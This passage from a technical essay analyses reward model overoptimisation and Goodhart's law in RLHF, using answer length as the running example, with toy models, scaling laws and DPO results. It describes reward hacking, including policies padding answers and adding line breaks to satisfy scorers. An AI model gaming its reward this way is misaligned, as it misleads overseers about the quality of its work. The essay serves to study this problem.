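$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(Z>x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

which means that extreme values are more common than under any exponential. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their gold reward stays about where it started, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is light-tailed and independent of a gold reward that has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

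The tilting factor explains the better outcome. With independent error, $e^{(X+Z)/\beta}$ factors into $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{Z/\beta}$, so the gold reward shifts exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors, and the error only uses up KL. This argument needs $e^{Z/\beta}$ to have a finite average, but that average is infinite when the error is heavy-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same question, presents the independence assumption as a consequence of studying regressional Goodhart, so catastrophic Goodhart is the regressional variant with heavy-tailed error.

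If a reward model adds a fixed amount per token, its error has the same kind of tail as the length distribution. Suppose a right answer earns one point, every 100 tokens earn another, and half of the reference policy's answers are right, whatever their length. An answer that scores 3 is then either right with 200 tokens or wrong with 300. The table shows how likely such an answer is to be right if lengths average 100 tokens.

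| Distribution of lengths | Right at a score of 3 | Right at a score of 10 | As scores rise further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 29 tokens | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | approaches 100% |
| Constant chance of stopping | 73% | 73% | stays at 73% |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 109 tokens | 74% | 61% | falls towards 50% |

If the chance of stopping is the same at each token, an extra 100 tokens always make an answer about 2.7 times rarer, so the odds that a high-scoring answer is right stay at 2.7 to 1. If lengths are log-normal, very long answers are common enough that an extreme score is evidence of almost nothing except length.

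The middle row falls between the main results of Kwa and colleagues. An exponential tail is light by their definition, but their guarantee for selecting answers above a score threshold requires a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) cover this case in *Whether or Where?*, for best-of-n with a bounded gold reward. They prove that the gold reward can approach its maximum when errors are normal, plateaus when their tails are exponential, and eventually returns to the reference average when their tails are heavier. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a related distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, and a strong one, where it is harmful. The middle row roughly matches the weak law and the bottom row the strong one, at least when over-optimising is compared with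 stopping earlier.

Heavy-tailed lengths are realistic, since log-normal distributions fitted the lengths for most prompts in the LMSYS conversations. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the reward from best-of-n still grows slowly for a family of heavy tails, but a log-normal tail is heavier than any in that family.

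A token limit is a simpler protection. If answers can't exceed 256 tokens, no wrong answer in the example can score above 2.56, so every answer above that score is right. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

Their measurements don't show whether length gives real reward models a heavy tail. They used two reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long. The rewards from a 1.4-billion-parameter model looked normally distributed, while those from Starling were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Neither test could detect a tail that comes from length, because the random sequences were all the same length and the samples from Llama had at most 133 tokens.

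### Error that depends on quality

Optimising against a reward model can make answers worse than the reference policy's only if the model's errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the falling gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed, although they don't rule out heavy-tailed error in OpenAI's reward models. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their spread varies with quality, the most extreme scores come from the quality level with the widest spread. If errors spread most widely on poor answers, best-of-n with enough draws does worse than picking at random.

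Length could have this effect if wrong answers tend to run longer. Suppose the rewards stay the same, but right answers average 100 tokens and wrong ones 150, each with a constant chance of stopping at every token. Best-of-2 then raises the share of right answers from 50% to 60%. But the chance that an answer is right falls from 68% at a score of 2 to 50% at 4.2 and 22% at 8. About one answer in 350 scores 8 or more, so a few hundred draws are enough to reach scores at which most answers are wrong. The reward per token never changes, and neither tail is heavy.

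This is closer to extremal than to regressional Goodhart, because a relation that holds at ordinary scores reverses at extreme ones. Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets and ranked them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, the accuracy of the selected answers never showed a statistically clear decline as $n$ grew. The clearest decline came from a reward model that was given only the answers. Its accuracy on one set peaked at $n=4$ and was six percentage points lower at $n=256$.

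### Choosing a longer answer or making one longer

Gao and colleagues also use length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and a policy trained against it may then write longer answers that are no more informative.

Suppose informativeness has a variance of 1, and length and quality each equal informativeness plus independent noise of variance 1. Existing answers that are two units longer than the mean are then one unit better on average, but padding an average answer by two units doesn't improve it.

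Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal variant for interventions like padding. They classify a failure as regressional or extremal if the regulator overlooks a shared cause but only selects among existing states. Best-of-n only selects, so by their definition it can't produce causal Goodhart. The exact tilted policy can't either, because it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the score. This leaves the average quality of answers with a given score unchanged. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely. They describe causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look similar in their experiments.

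Training with PPO or GRPO can act as an intervention on length, because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. A policy that earns reward for detail on questions that need it may start padding its answers to questions that don't. Sinha and colleagues' chart-reading models met a minimum length by adding line breaks, which is a clear case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*.

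To test for the causal variant, researchers can lengthen answers while keeping their content fixed, and check whether quality rises as much as it does among answers that are naturally longer. The padded mathematics solutions are only part of this test. Padding couldn't change whether a solution was correct, yet it made the DeBERTa reward model much more likely to prefer the correct one. People would also need to judge whether padding made the answers better or worse, but most rewriting experiments measure only the reward model's response.

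### Past the lengths in the training data

Gao and colleagues illustrate the extremal variant with hypothetical training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns that length is good without limit, although extra length stops helping beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

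Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In *model insufficiency*, the reward model has learned too simple a relation. Suppose the quality of an answer with $L$ tokens is $L/100 - L^2/50{,}000$, which peaks at 250 tokens, but the reward model was trained only on answers of 50 to 150 tokens. A straight line with a slope of 0.006 points per token is accurate to within 0.05 points over that range. If an answer grows from 100 tokens to 400, the line predicts a gain of 1.8 points, but the actual gain is zero. At 500 tokens, the line predicts a gain of 2.4 points, but the answer is 0.8 points worse than it was at 100.

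In a *change in regime*, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes past some boundary. An example is an answer that reaches the token limit and breaks off mid-sentence.

Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better, but they don't quantify this. They also expect extremal Goodhart to be the main reason for the eventual fall in gold reward, but they didn't test whether length caused the fall.

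A direct test would be to collect quality judgments on answers within and beyond the reward model's training lengths. If quality rises with reward at the same rate in both ranges, the problem is regressional. If the relation flattens or reverses only beyond the training lengths, the problem is extremal. A more practical check is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, since new data can correct a bad extrapolation but can't remove ordinary noise. In their analysis of repeated RLHF, Gao and colleagues likewise assume that retraining leaves the regressional part unchanged.

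### Does the policy need to know about the scorer?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues described adversarial Goodhart as the policy actively manipulating the proxy, and thought their models were too weak to do it. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite newer evidence that models can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, but they still list verbosity as a surface-level exploit, distinct from manipulating the judge. A policy needs no knowledge of the scorer to be verbose, and best-of-n sampling can produce verbosity without any training.

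Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category is broader. It includes *cobra effects*, in which a regulator offers an incentive and an agent earns it in an unintended way. The name comes from the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Read literally, this definition could cover all verbosity in RLHF, if a policy counts as an agent.

A more useful criterion is whether the policy models its scorer, because researchers can test this. They could vary the information the policy has about the judge while keeping the user's request the same, then see whether answer length follows the judge's preferences. The main length experiments, such as those by Singhal and colleagues, did not include such a test.

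### Early causal, late extremal?

A simple account matches the variants to stages of training. On that account, the early failure must be causal, because answers are still about as long as those in the reward model's training data and extrapolation can't be the problem. The failure becomes extremal later, when answers grow longer than those in the training data.

The early half of this account has a theoretical problem, because the first small steps of training resemble selection more than intervention. They mostly reweight answers that the policy already writes, along with any detail that accompanies their length.

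The results of Singhal and colleagues also count against it. If length and quality shared a cause, choosing the longest of eight existing answers should improve quality more than training a policy to write longer ones. But on WebGPT and RLCD, length-only PPO improved the win rate, while choosing the longest answer hardly did. Length and quality therefore had little correlation for an intervention to break. A reward for length on those datasets is better described as noise, which makes the early failure regressional. This isn't a clean test, since PPO with a KL penalty seems to have added content as well as words, and the simulated annotators may have favoured length.

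The late half has better support. In the experiment by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, the policy trained against a frozen classifier wrote answers nearly three times as long as the expert demonstrations and ended up worse than it started. Independent noise shouldn't push a policy below its starting point. Refitting the classifier prevented both problems, as one would expect if bad extrapolation had caused the damage. But the classifier had only eight inputs, so a full reward model might extrapolate better or worse.

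The WebGPT results are less clear. Standard PPO produced answers almost twice as long as those from length-only PPO, with about the same win rate. Quality may have stopped improving beyond some length, as the extremal account predicts, or length may have been mostly noise throughout.

The account is also wrong to measure "early" by how far training has moved the policy from the reference policy, because extremal failure depends on distance from the reward model's training data. If a policy starts out writing 1,000-token answers and its reward model learned from 200-token ones, the reward model is extrapolating from the first training step. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reference policy was close to the reward models' training data, because the reward models learned from pairs of answers that the policy itself had written. Developers who train against a reward model built from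 other models' answers can't assume that the two are close.

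## How does early verbosity fit the scaling laws for overoptimisation?

The scaling laws for overoptimisation describe how the total gold reward rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its reference. They have no separate curve for length, so they are compatible with early verbosity but aren't evidence for it. They also can't be used to detect it, because extra length can start to make answers worse long before the total gold reward peaks.

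### Two laws from a synthetic experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded how the gold score changed.

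They wrote the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which behaves like a distance. With the gold reward measured from its starting level, the two laws are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops rising. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, and interpret the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy reward as regressional Goodhart.

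Gao and colleagues chose the formula for their best-of-n law from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws.

The slope of the law for reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably doesn't hold there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated much worse to high KL. The law is therefore least reliable at low KL, the region that matters most for the claim that length is the steepest direction.

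### Where the gold reward peaks

Setting each slope to zero gives the position of the peak, and putting that position back into the law gives its height.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the gold reward | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
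| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(Gao and colleagues label a plot of the maximum best-of-n scores with $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.)

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks, or four times the KL. Reinforcement learning declines more gradually, losing its whole gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL.

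### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can withstand more optimisation. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in $\beta$ can move the gold reward's peak a long way, because the KL divergence at the peak is exponential in $\alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

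Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off either. It raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL, but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping the run early. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

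Retraining the reward model should help more. If developers split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the law predicts a gold reward of

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The extra gain is $\beta d\log k$, provided that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and the rounds' distances sum to $d$. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they note that it must fail when the rounds become very short.

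Gao and colleagues don't report how answer length or any other feature changed along these curves, so the same curve could come from a policy that became verbose in the first nat or only after the peak.

### A toy model with two features

A small invented example can show how a harmful feature can hide inside a rising total. Let length $L$ and quality $Q$ be independent under the reference policy, both following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rewards are

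$$\text{proxy} = 0.72L + 0.694Q, \qquad \text{gold} = Q + 0.2L - 0.3L^2.$$

The weight of 0.72 gives the proxy the same correlation with length as the WebGPT reward model had, and 0.694 brings the proxy's variance to 1. The coefficients in the gold reward are made up. They represent a reader who likes answers slightly longer than the reference's but dislikes much longer or much shorter ones.

Tilting with strength $\lambda$ shifts the mean of $L$ to $0.72\lambda$ and the mean of $Q$ to $0.694\lambda$, and leaves their spread unchanged. The KL divergence is $\lambda^2/2$, so $\lambda = \sqrt{2}\,d$. Measured from its starting mean, the gold reward is

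$$0.694\lambda + 0.2(0.72\lambda) - 0.3(0.72\lambda)^2 = 0.838\lambda - 0.1555\lambda^2 = d\,(1.185 - 0.311d).$$

This has exactly the form of the best-of-n law, with $\alpha = 1.185$ and $\beta = 0.311$. The peak is at $d = 1.185/0.622 = 1.905$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of $d^2 \approx 3.6$ nats.

Extra length becomes harmful much sooner. Its contribution to the gold reward is $0.2m - 0.3m^2$, where $m$ is the mean of $L$, and it peaks at $m = 1/3$. The policy reaches that point at $\lambda = 0.463$, after 0.11 nats.

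| KL, nats | Proxy gain | Mean length, standard deviations | Gold gain from quality | Gold gain from length | Total gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 | +0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.12 | 1.08 | −0.15 | 0.92 |
| 3.63 | 2.69 | 1.94 | 1.87 | −0.74 | 1.13 |
| 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.88 | 2.78 | −1.91 | 0.86 |
| 14.5 | 5.39 | 3.88 | 3.74 | −3.74 | 0.00 |

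More than two thirds of the rise in gold reward comes after extra length has become harmful. Gold reward rises steadily up to 3.6 nats, so someone watching only the total would miss that length is by then cancelling 40% of the gain from quality. If length had stopped growing at a third of a standard deviation while quality rose as before, the gain at 3.6 nats would have been 1.90 instead of 1.13.

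Length is partly an exploit from the first step, because one standard deviation of extra length raises the proxy reward by 0.72 points but at first raises the gold reward by only 0.2.

In this example, length and quality grow in a fixed ratio throughout the run, so length doesn't increase first. It does harm early only because its benefit to the reader runs out early. Evidence that verbosity hurts answers early in a run therefore wouldn't show that length increased before anything else.

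Stopping early is a crude remedy here. A KL budget of 0.11 nats would prevent all the harmful length but also lose 69% of the achievable gold gain, because it restricts quality as tightly as length.

Both turning points depend strongly on how much the proxy favours length. With a correlation of 0.134, as in one of the newer reward models, extra length becomes harmful at about 3.1 nats, but the total peaks only after more than 4,000 nats. The toy model would then predict no visible overoptimisation in any realistic run, even though the policy could still add some harmful length.

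The single-feature bonus runs by Wang and colleagues are the closest real counterpart to the toy model's separate columns. When a policy began to exploit the rewarded feature, its total score kept rising while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. But some of the affected models lost very little on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, so a broad measure of quality can miss an exploit that is obvious when researchers track the feature itself.

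### Humped curves without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces the same kind of hump. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two related methods, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three raise the implicit reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one. If $m$ is the difference between those two rewards, the losses are

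$$-\log\sigma(m)\ \text{for DPO}, \qquad (m-1)^2\ \text{for IPO}, \qquad \max(0,\,1-m)\ \text{for SLiC}.$$

They used each method to train the same three sizes of Pythia model as in their length regression, on 92,000 pairs of summaries. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with human-written ones, and they used the models' win rates in place of the gold reward. For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as KL increased.

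IPO overoptimised least, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. This may be partly because IPO's loss penalises a margin above 1, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens. But the difference can't fully explain the result, because SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1, and SLiC still performed about as well as DPO.

The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these data are not enough to distinguish the two laws.

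Model size mattered far more than in the PPO experiments. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted further in KL and began to overoptimise almost at once. Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference but that small reward models are easier to overoptimise. The DPO result is consistent with both findings because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

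Rafailov and colleagues attribute the overoptimisation to preference pairs constraining the policy too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one won by A and the other by B. The DPO loss is smallest when the policy treats A and B alike. It can do so by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both almost none and putting nearly everything on C, which nobody rated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so a policy has many ways to fit them while moving towards text unlike anything in the data, such as answers much longer than the training examples.

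If length were the only exploit, removing the reward for it should remove the hump. In the toy model the hump would disappear completely, because optimising a proxy that ignored length would keep raising the gold reward. But when Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, its win rate still rose with KL and then fell. They think the penalty may even have made the overoptimisation worse.

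Length therefore can't be the sole cause of overoptimisation in these runs, unless the penalty failed to remove the incentive to write more or overcorrected. The penalty might also have shifted optimisation onto another feature, as Lamparth and colleagues argue happened with confidence. Length could still be an early exploit, but other exploits seem to be enough to turn the curve downwards later.

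### How preference data limits the gain

The reward model's training data also limit how far optimisation can usefully go. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but the effect on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was irregular and they gave no law for it. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a policy has a KL budget of $K$ nats and its developers have $M$ preference comparisons, its gain in gold reward is at most

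$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The part with $K$ is the square-root bound derived earlier.

The part with $M$ comes from counting answers. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so on average the policy can't do better than the best of those $2pM$. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the best of that many answers exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the bound.

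The useful KL budget is therefore about $\log(pM)$ nats. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, regardless of the starting number.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach through best-of-n or tilting. A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in that peak when the labels always matched the gold scores, and 94.7% to 96.3% when noise changed about a third of the labels.

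The fit is good, but it tests only how the height of the peak depends on $M$, and not the dependence on $K$ or the point at which one limit takes over from the other. It also can't clearly identify the square root, because $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ have almost the same shape over this range of $M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better with noisy labels. Each increase in $M$ also came from adding new prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of comparisons from that of the variety of questions.

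The theory also doesn't account for verbosity, because it gives every answer an independent reward. Learning that one long answer is good therefore provides no information about other long answers. A real reward model generalises through features such as length, and a feature shared by all prompts takes little data to learn. For example, if the longer answer wins 55.7% of comparisons, as on WebGPT, about 300 comparisons are enough to place that rate two standard errors above 50%.

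Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. At 2,000, the average loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. But on WebGPT, a reward model that had perfectly learned to prefer the longer answer, and nothing else, would have a loss of 0.687. The datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, a near-chance loss doesn't rule out a length preference that a policy could exploit.

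### When the gold model favours length too

All these experiments use a stand-in for human judgment that may itself favour long answers. If both the proxy and the gold model overvalue length, padding will raise both scores, and the exploit will look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model but not the one between the gold model and what people want, and they warn that errors may be correlated across reward models.

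Suppose that, in the toy model, the gold model adds an undeserved 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length. The measured gold reward then peaks at 7.4 nats instead of 3.6. A developer who stopped there would measure a gain of 2.31, but the true gain would be 0.92, 18% less than at the true peak. Extra length would also seem to help until 1.3 nats, when it actually stops helping at about a twelfth of that.

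Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give direct evidence in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models share errors of this kind. They pretrained five versions of T5, a family of language models, that differed only in random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. When one model picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run also overrated its choice, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower.

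Combining reward models from different pretraining runs reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. Summaries became too verbose when policies were trained for quality and too short when they were trained for factual accuracy, and combining reward models didn't prevent either. Eisenstein and colleagues worried that their larger evaluator, trained on the same preferences, would repeat the smaller models' mistakes, so they checked its judgements against PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

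Disagreement between judges can't reveal a preference for length that they all share. If each judge's score is the true quality plus a common error plus an individual error, subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels the common error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point formally. Averaging the scores doesn't help either, because it shrinks the individual errors but leaves the common one unchanged.

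The objection does less to weaken the finding that the gold reward eventually falls. A gold model that overvalues length would score padded answers too highly, so it is hard to attribute a fall in its score to that bias. The bias would instead make the gold reward appear to peak too late, hiding the early stage in which verbosity has begun to make answers worse.

A judge can also be biased towards shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three preferred the longer answer, Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A judge that undervalues length would make the peak appear too early and could make useful detail look like an exploit. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model than GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o result doesn't establish which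 way their win rates are biased.
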